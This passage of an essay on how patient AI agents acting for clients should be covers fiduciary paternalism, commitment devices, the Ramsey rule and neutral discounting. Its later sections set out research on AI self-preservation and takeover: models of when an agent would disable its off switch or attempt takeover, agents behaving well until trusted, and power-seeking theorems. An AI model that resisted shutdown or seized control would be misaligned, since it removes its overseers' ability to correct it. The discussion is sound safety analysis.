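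Skalse and Abate's result shows why it is risky to learn a person's preferences at one level of patience and advise them at another. An agent that did this with the two gym-goers could not tell which of them it should send to exercise.

The claim about a fiduciary's duty also depends on why the principal chooses badly. Puaschunder (2021), in *Data Fiduciary in Order to Alleviate Principal-Agent Problems*, attributes people's sharing of personal data without foreseeing the consequences over time to an extreme form of hyperbolic discounting. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, ran an online field experiment and found that such choices come from uncertainty about the risks rather than temptation. People who share too much because they can't judge the risk need better information, so a fiduciary that was patient on their behalf would not solve their problem.

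AI developers' published guidance recognises users' long-term interests but stops well short of a duty to correct their impatience. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and warns that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. Anthropic accepts that users may rely on the model in ways they would endorse on reflection, but it also wants the model to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way the model disagrees with, the model can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way.

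OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives more weight to deference. The company aims to maximise users' autonomy and, to avoid paternalism, prefers rules that users can override implicitly. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits the company to optimising responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit them. Neither company sets a discount rate. Under guidance like this, an agent managing savings would warn a client about an early withdrawal and then make it.

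### Whether people want the correction

One test of the charge of paternalism is whether people choose to restrain themselves when they can. Economists study this by offering commitment devices, arrangements that limit a person's own later choices. In the best-known trial, reported by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin in 2006, a bank in the Philippines offered 710 current and former clients a savings account that they could not draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, and 28% of the clients opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group.

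Demand for these commitments varies a great deal with what people have to give up. In another Philippine trial, Karlan, Xavier Giné and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers an account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later, and only 11% signed up. John Beshears and colleagues asked Americans to divide a sum between an ordinary account and a restricted one, both paying 22% interest. People put 39% of the money into the restricted account when early withdrawals carried a 10% penalty, and 56% when they were impossible. That increase is hard to explain unless some of them wanted to be kept from withdrawing early.

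But signing up is weaker evidence than it looks. Anett John let low-income savers in the Philippines choose a deposit schedule and a penalty for breaking it, and 55% of those who joined defaulted and paid the penalty. In an experiment with 1,248 gym members, Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered contracts that rewarded going more often and others that rewarded going less. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. They can't all have known what they needed protection from, so an agent should not treat a single click on "lock my savings" as a considered judgement.

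Studies of default saving seemed at first to show that people are happy for someone else to be patient for them. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that 86% of employees hired after a large American company began automatic enrolment belonged to its pension plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before. Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi offered workers a plan that committed them to saving part of their future pay rises. At the first company to try it, 78% of those offered the plan joined, and their saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay over 40 months.

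Later estimates are lower. In 2024 James Choi and colleagues followed nine American plans for longer and accounted for people who change jobs, cash out their pensions or opt out of automatic increases. They estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, and automatic increases by another 0.3%. Beshears and colleagues studied Britain's extension of automatic enrolment to small employers and found that each month of the policy added £32 to £38 to the average employee's pension savings and £7 to their unsecured debt.

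These results give an agent less justification for correcting impatience than the early ones did. Many of the employees Madrian and Shea studied stayed at the low contribution rate the company had picked for them, which suggests inertia more than approval. People also undo some of the saving that others arrange for them, either because they are still impatient or because they need the money.

Experiments on choosing for someone else raise a further doubt. Fenja Ziegler and Richard Tunney found in 2012 that people choosing between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones became less impulsive the more distant their relationship to the person they were choosing for. Distance may improve judgement, but Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels (2021) found a less flattering explanation for a similar pattern. Their participants decided which earlier and later payments another person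 could choose from. Participants often removed the impatient options even when they could have given advice instead, and even when all the payments were delayed, so they could not have been correcting present bias. They seemed to be fitting the other person's choices to their own ideals. An agent trained on human judgements of what is good for other people could do the same.

### Advising, asking first and overriding

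A person's short-term wishes may be more than temptations, and as real as their long-term ones. Stuart Armstrong's *Humans are not agents* describes a person who would prefer not to live beyond a hundred, but who every year wants to live until the next, and always will. An agent that follows the long-term wish will one day let someone die who wants to live, while one that follows the short-term wish will keep them alive indefinitely, which they have said they don't want. It doesn't help much that the person has wanted the limit for a century, because it would be strange to let their past wishes override what they want now.

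The agent also can't always settle the matter by asking the person which wish should take priority. In Armstrong's example, the person has no firm view on this and will adopt that of whichever of two philosophers they meet first, and the agent schedules their meetings. Whichever meeting it schedules first, the agent will help create the preference it then serves. An ordinary financial agent has a milder form of this power when it chooses whether to show a client her current balance or her projected income at 80.

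Control over someone's options is a stronger form of the same power. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2024), in *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?*, describe a doctoral student, Alice, who counts the effort of her current project in full and the effort of all later projects at a third. After a first project that takes 6 units of effort, she can finish with three projects of 2 units each, two of 1 and 6, or three of 1, 3 and 7. She plans to take the first route, for a total of 12 units. But she chooses the easier next project each time and ends up on the third route, for a total of 17.

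Her adviser, Bob, can prevent this by withdrawing the project that costs 3. Alice then finishes at a total cost of 13 by doing the project that costs 6, which is the one that interests Bob. If he had withdrawn the project that costs 1 instead, she would have kept to her own plan and finished at a total cost of 12. Bob also has to leave Alice's preferred route open to get her to start, because she would give up immediately if she saw only the route he wants her to take. Alice is better off than she would have been without him, but he has used her present bias for his own ends, and she may never notice.

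An agent that only gives advice can be as patient as it likes, provided it is honest about what it recommends and why, because the person still makes the decision. Prior consent goes further, because the person authorises the agent to resist some of their later requests. Thaler and Benartzi's workers did this when they signed up to save their pay rises, although they could leave at any time. An agent overrides the person when it acts on its own discount rate without permission or against a refusal. Temporal neutrality and the argument from later selves would, if sound, justify being more patient than the person, but neither shows that an agent may impose that patience on someone who has understood the trade-off and said no.

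This distinction helps with the client who wants her locked savings back. Suppose she agreed to give a week's notice. Present bias gives extra weight only to what is available at once, so if she asks for money she can't touch for a week, present bias towards spending it is not her reason. If she doesn't withdraw the request, it probably reflects a change in her circumstances, a change of mind or steady impatience. Because she agreed to the notice period, the agent can hold her to it. Refusing her after that would mean putting the interests of her 65-year-old self above her settled wishes now.

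## The case for a neutral rate of time preference

The client with the locked savings is the same woman at 45 and at 65, but any money she leaves may go to a niece, a charity or descendants not yet born. A long-lived agent could still be managing it for them a century from now. On the neutral view, the agent should give equal weight to equal well-being whenever it occurs, and discount a later benefit only for the chance that it never arrives. This is a stronger claim than neutrality within one life, because the person who waits and the person who gains may be different people.

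Sidgwick argued for neutrality between people too. He held that, from an impartial point of view, the date at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness, except that distant happiness is less certain. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, connects this to universalizability. A moral judgement may favour one person because they are poorer or in more pain, but not simply because of who they are, and a later birth date does not seem a relevant difference either. Yet at a pure time preference of 2% a year, a life that begins 35 years from now counts for half as much as an identical life that begins today.

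The most quoted statement of the view comes from the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", attributed it to "the weakness of the imagination", and assumed that the nation would not do it. He worked out the consequences of this assumption but gave no further argument for it, so the moral case rests on Sidgwick's point.

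### The Ramsey rule

An agent can be neutral about well-being and still want interest on money. Economists express this with a formula that grew out of Ramsey's paper:

r = ρ + ηg.

Here r is the yearly return a saver should require to give up consumption now for more later, and g is the yearly growth of consumption. ρ is pure time preference, without any allowance for death or risk. η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If someone's consumption rises by 1%, the well-being they get from one more dollar falls by about η%.

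The ηg term discounts for growing wealth. If a family's consumption grows by g, an extra dollar will do about ηg less good next year, so the family needs a return of about ηg to break even on saving it, plus ρ for impatience.

With growth of 2% and η = 1.5, a neutral agent (ρ = 0) requires a return of 3%, while an agent with a pure time preference of 3% requires 6%. The neutral agent would therefore turn down a safe investment that paid 2%. The neutral agent values $10,000 in twenty years at about $5,500 today, and the impatient agent at about $3,000.

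The growth term can also be negative. If a client's consumption will fall by 2% a year in retirement, the neutral agent's required return is −3%, so it should save for her even in an account that loses 2.5% a year to inflation. An agent with a pure time preference of 3% would refuse any account that lost money. Arrow considers the growth term fairly uncontroversial, and economists' long dispute has been about ρ.

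### What remains for a machine that does not age

In a 2010 online discussion of machine goals, one participant argued that a long-lasting machine would have little reason to discount the future. Discounting that only reflects death and other hazards is instrumental, so designers should leave it out of an agent's ultimate goals. A machine that does not age and is unlikely to die also lacks two of the usual causes of discounting. Something might still destroy it, such as a large object from space, but that risk changes over time, so the machine should estimate it as it goes rather than have a fixed rate built in.

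This is good engineering advice. If designers build in a discount for the risk that a client's investment fails, an agent that also forecasts this risk will discount twice. Impatience left over from training would have the same effect. If the client then moves her money into an insured account, the agent will keep discounting for a risk she no longer faces.

Even an agent with no pure time preference has reasons to discount. *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?*, an essay for donors, lists several. Extinction or economic collapse could make the money useless, someone could tax, seize or steal it, and later generations might not spend it as the donor wished. If the combined risk is 0.5% a year, a gift planned for a century from now keeps about 61% of its value.

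But the argument does not establish neutrality. The other participant in the discussion was defending impatience for its own sake, not as a stand-in for risk. The first replied that agents can have any ultimate goals, including discounting, without having to justify them to anyone. So removing discounting for instrumental reasons, such as risk, leaves open whether any pure impatience should remain. The AI agent's own durability also matters less than it seems to, since a client's pension will be worth the same to her whether or not the agent that arranged it is still running.

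### How much a neutral planner would save

Ramsey noticed that his theory implied far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. He imagined a family with an income of £500 a year. Spending £200 a year gives it 3 units of well-being, spending £500 gives it 5, and spending £5,000 gives it 8, the most that money can provide. Ramsey calculated that the family should live on about £200 and save about £300.

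John Maynard Keynes gave Ramsey a simple way to see why the family should spend about £200 a year. At that level, spending one more pound adds about 1/60 of a unit. But the family is saving £300 a year, so saving one pound less delays its whole climb to the maximum by 1/300 of a year. For that time it has 3 units a year instead of 8, so it loses 5/300, or 1/60 of a unit. If the family spent much more than £200, the loss from the delay would exceed the gain from the extra spending.

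A modern example is a family trust of $1 million that earns 5% a year forever. With no pure time preference (ρ = 0) and η = 1.5, the Ramsey rule gives 5% = 1.5g, so the family's spending should grow by 3.33% a year. The fund has to grow as fast as the spending it supports, so the trustees must reinvest two thirds of its income. The family would spend about $16,700 of the $50,000 earned in the first year and would not spend $50,000 a year until about year 33. With a pure time preference of 3%, the family would start by spending about $36,700 a year.

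In this model, a neutral planner saves a share 1/η of income, whatever the rate of return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) applies the model to values three economists used in work on climate change, again assuming a 5% return.

| Economist | ρ | η | Share of income to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Cline | 0% | 1.5 | 67% |
| William Nordhaus | 3% | 1 | 40% |
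| Nicholas Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 98% |

The encyclopedia calls the last figure outlandish, especially because it would apply however poor the society was. Arrow thinks even two thirds would put an unacceptable strain on any generation. He concludes that pure time preference must be above zero, and very tentatively suggests 1%.

Yet with Arrow's 1% the family trust would still have to reinvest 53% of its income, so neutrality isn't the only cause of the high saving rate. The rate also depends on the model's assumptions that returns never fall, however much people invest, and that inventions won't make later generations richer without any saving. A higher η would also lower the rate, to a third of income at η = 3. But η also determines how far an agent should favour poor people over rich ones, so nobody can choose it just to get a comfortable saving rate.

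Most of the pressure to save comes from planning for an endless future. If the same $1 million had to support one person for exactly twenty years, with nothing left over, a neutral agent would spend about $58,800 in the first year, which is more than the fund earns. Ramsey observed that someone with a finite life will save less than someone who lives forever. The objection is therefore serious for an agent that manages a charity's or a dynasty's money, but much weaker for one that manages a single person's retirement.

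Discounting can also produce results that are hard to accept. The encyclopedia describes a model in which production depends on a resource that will run out. If planners discount later well-being at any positive rate, the plan they judge best lets consumption dwindle to nothing in the long run, whereas without discounting it can grow indefinitely. The economist Tjalling Koopmans concluded from this that planners should examine what a discount rate implies in the world they face before committing to it.

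### Futures without an end

Koopmans also found a logical difficulty, which Peter Diamond developed in 1965. They showed that a ranking of futures that go on forever cannot treat all periods equally if it has two modest properties, monotonicity and continuity. A ranking is monotonic if a future that is better at some date and worse at none always ranks higher. It is continuous if very small changes to a future never make its rank jump.

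A simple case shows the conflict. Imagine a future with no well-being in any year, and add one happy year. If all years count equally, it makes no difference whether the happy year comes first or a million years from now. But on one common measure of closeness, two futures are nearly identical if they differ only in the very distant future. Moving the happy year later therefore brings the future that contains it arbitrarily close to the one without it. Continuity then implies that the happy year adds nothing, although monotonicity requires it to add something.

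A defender of neutrality can object that this measure of closeness already assumes impatience, because it treats distant differences as small. This objection is fair against this version of the argument, but it does not supply a ranking. Arrow restates the problem without topology. Suppose only the first generation can make a certain investment, and each dollar it gives up brings every later generation a tiny gain. If the gains go on forever, they outweigh any sacrifice, so the first generation ought to invest more unless it has already invested everything.

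Economists have looked for ways to compare endless futures without summing well-being over all time. Under the overtaking criterion, one plan beats another if, from some date onwards, its running total of well-being is never lower. If the two totals keep overtaking each other forever, neither plan wins. Sometimes there is no best plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives David Gale's example of a cake that never spoils and has to last forever. Making an uneven division more even improves it, but dividing the cake equally among endless days gives everybody nothing.

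A real agent can avoid the paradoxes because no future is certain to be endless. Under a constant 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, humanity can expect another thousand years. If well-being in each year also has an upper and a lower limit, the expected total is finite, so an agent can coherently give everyone who gets to live the same weight. This extinction risk does little to solve the problem of excessive saving, because the 98% figure is already based on a 0.1% rate.

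### Ethics or markets

Economists also disagree about what kind of question this is. On what Arrow calls the ethical approach, a discount rate expresses a moral judgement about what people owe the future, while on the descriptive approach it should match what the money could earn elsewhere. The United States government took the descriptive approach when it set a rate of 10% for public investment in 1972 and when it lowered that rate to 7% in 1992. A dollar received in fifty years is worth less than a cent today at 10% and about 3 cents at 7%.

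The market does not offer a single interest rate for an agent to copy. Arrow points out that an investor who bought only short-term American government bills between 1889 and 1978 would have earned about 1% a year after inflation. At that rate, a dollar received 50 years from now is worth about 61 cents today.

A better argument for the descriptive side extends Fisher's separation result to a planner who cares a great deal about future people. Over fifty years, $1,000 grows to about $2,700 in a project that returns 2% a year, but to about $11,500 in a market that returns 5%, so the planner should invest in the market and give future people the larger sum. Caplin and Leahy show that a government able to move money between old and young in each period should generally use the market rate to judge projects, even if it gives future generations more weight than the market does.

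The ethical rate is still needed to decide how much to leave for later. Caplin and Leahy also observe that market prices reflect only the preferences of people who take part in markets, and future generations can't take part. That limits what an agent can learn from an interest rate about how much its client's descendants should receive.

### Less for the old

Neutrality between generations has an unexpected consequence for the old. Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, starts with a society in which everyone lives for two periods, first young and then old, and everyone consumes the same amount. Suppose a planner can give one extra unit of consumption to an old person today. Let M be the amount that the planner thinks would do as much good if it went to a young person today instead. Let R be the amount that this young person would want in old age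 in exchange for giving up one unit now.

One unit for today's old person is then as good as M units for today's young person, and that is as good as M × R units for the same young person in old age. The first and last of these gifts both go to old people, one period apart. The exchange rate between them is therefore the planner's social discount rate, s:

1 + s = R × M.

Impatient people want compensation for waiting, so R is above 1. If the planner respects their impatience and sets s to zero, M has to be below 1, which means that a unit given to an old person counts for less than a unit given to a young one.

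The effect is large because it compounds over a lifetime. Eden calculates that if people discount their own future at 4% a year, η is 1 and all generations count equally, the best policy gives 80-year-olds a tenth of what 20-year-olds consume. Someone who looks ahead from the age of 20 and discounts old age would choose to have more while young. The policy gives every future generation what it would choose at 20, and the only losers are people who are already old. In another case, with a market rate of 6% and a social rate of 1.5%, Eden reports that an extra $6 for a 20-year-old is better than an extra $100 for an 80-year-old. (Compounding the gap between those two rates over sixty years gives a figure nearer $7.40.)

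A planner can avoid favoring the young by also overriding people's impatience about their own lives. R is then 1 in the planner's calculations, and old and young count equally at a social rate of zero. But the planner will then sometimes choose what nobody wants. Eden's result is therefore most awkward for a compromise in which an agent defers to each person about their own life but is neutral between generations. If such an agent managed one budget for a whole family, it would repeatedly favor moving money from the grandmother to her grandson.

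### From governments to hired agents

Ramsey used a neutral rate in his 1928 paper, but he had discounted the future in a talk three years earlier. He told a private discussion society in Cambridge that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that the present value of this "at compound interest is almost nothing". Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, is convinced by the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was expressing his personal discount rate in the talk and writing about the rate for public decisions in the paper. If one person can reasonably hold both rates, the arguments for a neutral government do not automatically apply to an agent that one person has hired.

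University trustees are the nearest human precedent. Hansmann (1990), *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, quotes James Tobin, who describes trustees as guardians of the future who treat their institution as immortal and are supposed to have "a zero subjective rate of time preference". Hansmann doubts that this justifies building up large funds. Later students will probably be richer than today's, so fairness is a reason to spend now. Endowments had earned about 4% a year after inflation while income per person grew by about 2%, so by the Ramsey rule a neutral trustee should save more only if η is below 2. It still makes sense to ask trustees to be neutral between current and future students, because donors gave the money for a long series of students.

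The best case for extending neutrality to personal agents is that their decisions also affect people who never hired them. A client's impatience may justify spending her own money early, but it doesn't justify leaving her great-niece with less. If millions of agents manage savings for decades, their discount rates will affect how much a society leaves to later generations. Agents that copy their clients' time preferences give those generations no say, whereas Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke have shown that a planner who does give them a say will usually be more patient than anyone alive.

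The best reply is that this argument also leads to a conclusion hardly anyone accepts. If an agent must ignore when a person lives because a moral judge would, it must also ignore who hired it and give the client's money to whichever living stranger needs it most. A client may favour herself, and her agent acts with her permission. Arrow similarly thinks that each generation may give itself extra weight while treating all later generations alike, because people need not comply fully with impersonal morality.

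The reply seems right about money that is still the client's own. If we rejected it, a neutral agent could trade 1,000 units of her well-being now for 1,001 in twenty years, even though someone else may receive them. But once she has put money into a trust for her niece's children and grandchildren, she has decided how much to give up for them. Unless she has said otherwise, the agent running the trust has no reason to favour those born first.

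## The case for a short horizon, and whether patience makes agents seek power

An agent that runs a family trust without favouring those born first has plans that stretch over a century. Some AI safety researchers would rather nobody built such an agent, because of what it might do to protect those plans from the people who can switch it off. An agent with a goal for the year 2100 may lose nearly everything it cares about if its owner deletes it next month. The safety case for a short horizon is that an agent that cares only about this week would lose almost nothing, so it has little reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown, even if its designers got its goals wrong.

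One participant in the online debate about machine values proposed hard-wiring a steep discount rate into every AI for much this reason. They expected people's wishes to change in ways programmers could not foresee, so people would need to keep influencing machines by offering rewards that only people could supply. A patient machine could save and invest until it no longer needed those rewards, while an impatient one would spend what it earned and keep working for more. The other participant answered that a powerful enough machine would get its way whatever its discount rate, so designers should give it the right goals instead. That is good advice if designers know how to do it, but more recent arguments for short horizons start from the possibility that they will fail.

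The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), suggests that an agent's horizon may be easier for designers to control and check than the rest of its goals, because it is a coarse property. A long horizon gives an agent time to gain power and then use it. It also makes temporary sacrifices worthwhile, such as behaving well until people trust the agent enough to deploy it. A myopic agent has less time, and Carlsmith thinks it is more likely to give up power once it has finished using it. But he warns that a very capable system may be able to do great harm even in a short time, so a horizon that is safe for one system may be too long for a faster one.

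In *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen and four co-authors proposed that governments prohibit developers from building long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability. Such agents prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. Cohen and his co-authors argued that nobody can test a sufficiently capable one both safely and informatively. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape control is dangerous, but if the test gives it no such chance, the agent may notice this and behave well until it has one. A highly capable agent managing a pension for thirty years would seem to fall under the ban, even if its patience suited the client.

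### What the theorems about power prove

These arguments assume that power is useful for most long-term goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this assumption into mathematics. They define an agent's power in a situation s as the average value it could attain from there across many possible goals:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average of [V(s) − R(s)].

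For each goal, V(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a weighted average per period, so it doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

Suppose the reward for each state of the world is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2 at every discount factor γ. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states will pick the better one, so its power is 2/3, also at every discount factor. A third agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but must come straight back. Its power is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0, because it looks only one step ahead and sees two options. Its power falls to 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and 0.58 as γ approaches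 1, because a patient agent takes into account that it can be in the neighbouring state only every other period. On this measure, patience makes lasting options count for more than fleeting ones, so it does not always raise an agent's power.

Shutting down rules out every other state an agent could end up in. Suppose an agent can either shut down or walk down a corridor to one of three rooms, where it can stay permanently. There are 120 ways to assign five different rewards to the off state, the corridor and the three rooms. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward compares the off state with the three rooms, so it prefers shutdown in 30 of the 120 cases. An agent that cares only about the next reward (γ = 0) compares the off state with the corridor, so it prefers shutdown in 60 cases and has no general tendency to avoid it.

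Turner and colleagues prove a general version of the first result. For agents that maximise average reward (the limiting case γ = 1), most reward functions make it best to avoid any given state that the agent could never leave, provided it has enough other places to end up. "Most" here means that if you shuffle a reward function's values among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour avoiding the state as favour ending up there. A separate result applies at any discount factor γ above 0. If one action leads to a copy of everything another action offers and also to something more, the first tends to be the better choice. This result requires symmetries that few environments have.

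Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with γ near 1 would gather resources at other agents' expense. They also stress that their results cover agents that choose perfectly, which trained systems rarely do. Turner's later dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the theorems to many imperfect ways of making decisions and showed how to carry incentives over from one discount rate to another.

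### How much an agent would pay to stay on

Counting goals does not reveal how strongly an agent would resist shutdown, or how much patience it takes. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, addresses this with a small model. If we take its time steps to be years, an agent earns a reward of 1 for every year it runs, and each year there is a chance p that people shut it down for good. If it accepts this risk, its expected discounted reward is

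1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

Alternatively, the agent can spend the first year removing the risk, for example by disabling its off switch. It then earns nothing that year and pays a one-off cost C, but afterwards it collects its reward forever. This is worth

γ/(1 − γ) − C.

If C is zero, the agent gains from removing the risk whenever γ is above 1/(1 + √p). For a 1% yearly chance of shutdown, this threshold is about 0.91. If C is 10 years' reward, it rises to about 0.975. The table gives the highest C that agents with different discount factors would accept.

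| Discount factor | Approximate yearly rate | Highest cost at a 1% yearly risk | Highest cost at a 10% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | Not worth it even for free | 3.7 years' reward |
| 0.95 | 5% | 2.2 | 12.1 |
| 0.975 | 2.5% | 10.2 | 30.8 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.7 | 89.8 |

Someone who discounts at 5% a year falls between the two thresholds. An AI that valued its own operation and had this person's patience would disable its off switch if that were easy, and accept the risk of shutdown if it were hard. Human-like patience is therefore not a reliable safeguard. In this case, the difficulty of resisting shutdown protects people, and that difficulty depends on security and oversight as well as on the agent's goals.

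The last column shows that an agent has more reason to resist when people are more likely to shut it down. Saklakov extends the model to a game in which each side anticipates the other. If the agent would lose nothing by taking over, people who realise this should shut it down first, so no stable peace is possible.

The threshold of 0.91 means less than it seems to, because it depends on how long a period is. When C is zero, the agent gives up only one period's reward to remove the risk. If it could remove a 1% yearly risk in a day instead of a year, it would gain from doing so even if it kept only about 15% of a reward's value for each year of delay. Few useful assistants would be that impatient. When C is 10 years' reward, shortening the period barely changes the threshold.

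Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that a failed attempt ends all reward, and C is again zero. With a 90% chance of success and a 1% yearly risk of shutdown, the threshold rises from 0.91 to about 0.946, so someone who discounts at 5% would only just find the attempt worthwhile. With a 50% chance of success, the threshold is about 0.990. An agent that accepts the shutdown risk can expect to run for about a hundred years, so it has a lot to lose by attempting a takeover.

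But as γ approaches 1, the value of running forever grows without limit, while accepting the risk is never worth more than about 100 years' reward. A patient enough agent would therefore give up any finite amount of reward to remove the risk, and would take a gamble with any fixed chance of success. A neutral planner likewise recommends extreme saving when the future is endless, and a finite horizon remedies both problems. A neutral agent whose job ends after thirty years would give up at most about 3 years' reward to remove a 1% yearly risk. If its job lasted less than fifteen years, it would not give up even the first year's reward. A fixed end date can limit the incentive to resist without making the agent impatient, as long as the agent does not care what happens after that date.

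Saklakov's conclusions are more alarming. Citing Turner and colleagues, the paper states that an agent without built-in respect for human control would resist shutdown for "almost all" reward functions. Turner and colleagues proved this only for most reward functions, which can be a bare majority. In Saklakov's model, C is enormous for a well-designed agent, because the agent counts harming or disobeying people as a loss in itself. Such an agent does not resist at any of the discount factors in the table. So an agent's patience affects whether it resists shutdown only if its values don't already decide that.

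### Whether agents would pursue power because it is useful

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that arguments of this kind usually skip a step. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates the claim that power would help with most goals from the claim that most agents would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish this.

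One of Thorstad's objections is to counting states. Suppose we replace the off state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has thirty states and there are three rooms at the end of the corridor, a patient agent with random rewards will prefer Dreamland 30 times out of 33. So either we can make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent will treat being in Dreamland as much the same as being off. Thorstad favours the second answer, but if he is right, we can predict little about what an agent will do from the number of states it could reach.

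He also questions whether the shuffled reward functions are relevant to real agents. People who help an old woman across the street instead of robbing her were raised in a way that made the opposite values unlikely, so their values are not just luck. They are no more likely to commit a crime because there are many they could commit. Training similarly makes some goals much more likely than others.

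This is a strong objection to using the theorems to predict a trained agent's goals. It is a weaker objection to Saklakov's model, which assumes from the start that the agent values its own operation. That agent may or may not also have values that count against resisting. Thorstad expects capable systems to have such values, and reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. However, a language model can give the right answer to a question like this and still behave badly in the middle of a task.

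In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives more credence to the idea that agents seek power. He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes, and considers agents with randomly drawn goals. If one option lets such an agent do everything another option would and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. Survival usually meets this condition, because an agent that is still running can do nothing and get the same result as if it were off.

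But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then the agent's goals matter. Suppose ten outcomes are possible. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the other nine perfect will take the first option, which guarantees a perfect outcome. An agent that wants a single outcome and finds the rest worthless will take the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. No general ranking by power can predict both choices. Tarsney proves that this problem affects every possible ranking unless we know more about where the agents' goals came from.

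Tarsney adds an important exception. Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost anything with near certainty, would tempt agents with almost any goals, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek it. Where even the most powerful agents can't hope for that much, and trying is risky, the usefulness of power is a much weaker guide to whether agents will seek it. An agent with access to one client's accounts is much closer to this second situation. Tarsney leaves open how often agents would seek power when they have little chance of success and failure would set them back badly, which is what we would most need to know about the agents now in use.

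Tarsney's model doesn't explicitly include time preference, because his agents care only about final outcomes. But we can describe an agent with a short horizon in his terms as one that is indifferent between outcomes that differ only after the horizon. Power over those outcomes is worth nothing to the agent, though it may still want power over what happens sooner.

### Doing long projects with short horizons

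A short horizon makes an agent less useful to a patient client. With a discount factor of 0.90, just below the threshold of 0.91, a benefit twenty years away keeps 12% of its value, and one thirty years away keeps 4%. An agent managing a pension with this factor would spend most of the money long before the client retired. A horizon that always stayed one year ahead would be worse, because the agent would never have a reason to save for anything later.

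Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in a 2022 essay that people can largely avoid this trade-off. They think the world is so unpredictable that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches, so AI systems would have their greatest advantage in tasks with short-term goals. People could set a company's long-term strategy and use AI systems with short-term goals to carry it out, without falling far behind a rival that gave the whole job to an AI with long-term goals.

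*Scheming AIs* (2023), also by Carlsmith, explains how an agent with a short horizon could help write a long-term strategy. Suppose an agent proposes a thirty-year savings plan, and an actuary grades it the same week. Even if the agent wants only a good grade that week, it has to produce a plan that the actuary thinks will work for thirty years. The actuary has to be able to recognise such a plan but need not be able to write one. Carlsmith considers this quite a bit safer than giving an AI a long-term goal directly, though he agrees that someone could fairly easily turn such a system into a dangerous long-term planner. The approach also depends on the quality of the grading, because the agent has no reason to avoid a flaw that will appear in year 25 if the actuary can't see it now.

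However, people may not want to grade every step. In his earlier report, Carlsmith expects demand for agents that pursue long-term goals themselves, because people want factories, companies and scientific projects to run with less and less supervision. Meta's Muse agent already takes on yearlong goals. If one company's agents can work for a year without review and another's need a grade every week, the second company will face pressure to change.

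Long-term goals may also appear without anyone choosing them. Carlsmith thinks that using rewards to train an agent on tasks with many steps is likely to make it look far ahead by default. Some participants in online discussions of AI safety go further and argue that capable agents can hardly avoid long-term goals. In their view, even an agent that only wants to get past a rock today has to think of the rock as something that lasts, so it needs much the same understanding of the distant future as a patient agent. They also say that nobody knows how to separate this understanding from caring about the future, so most systems that can think about the long term will also have goals for it.

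Plenty of clever people understand the long term but don't care about it. An agent could do the same, but today's training methods may not produce such an agent when developers ask for one. Choosing a discount factor for training doesn't guarantee it either, since a trained system may learn goals that differ from the ones its developers rewarded. Experiments are needed to find out whether developers can measure and change a language model's time preferences.

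### Short horizons and recklessness

Even if developers could make agents reliably short-sighted, they might not like the result. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) studied agents that have to stop when they run out of a resource, such as money or a user's patience. Like shareholders with limited liability, such an agent cannot lose more than it has, and any further loss falls on someone else.

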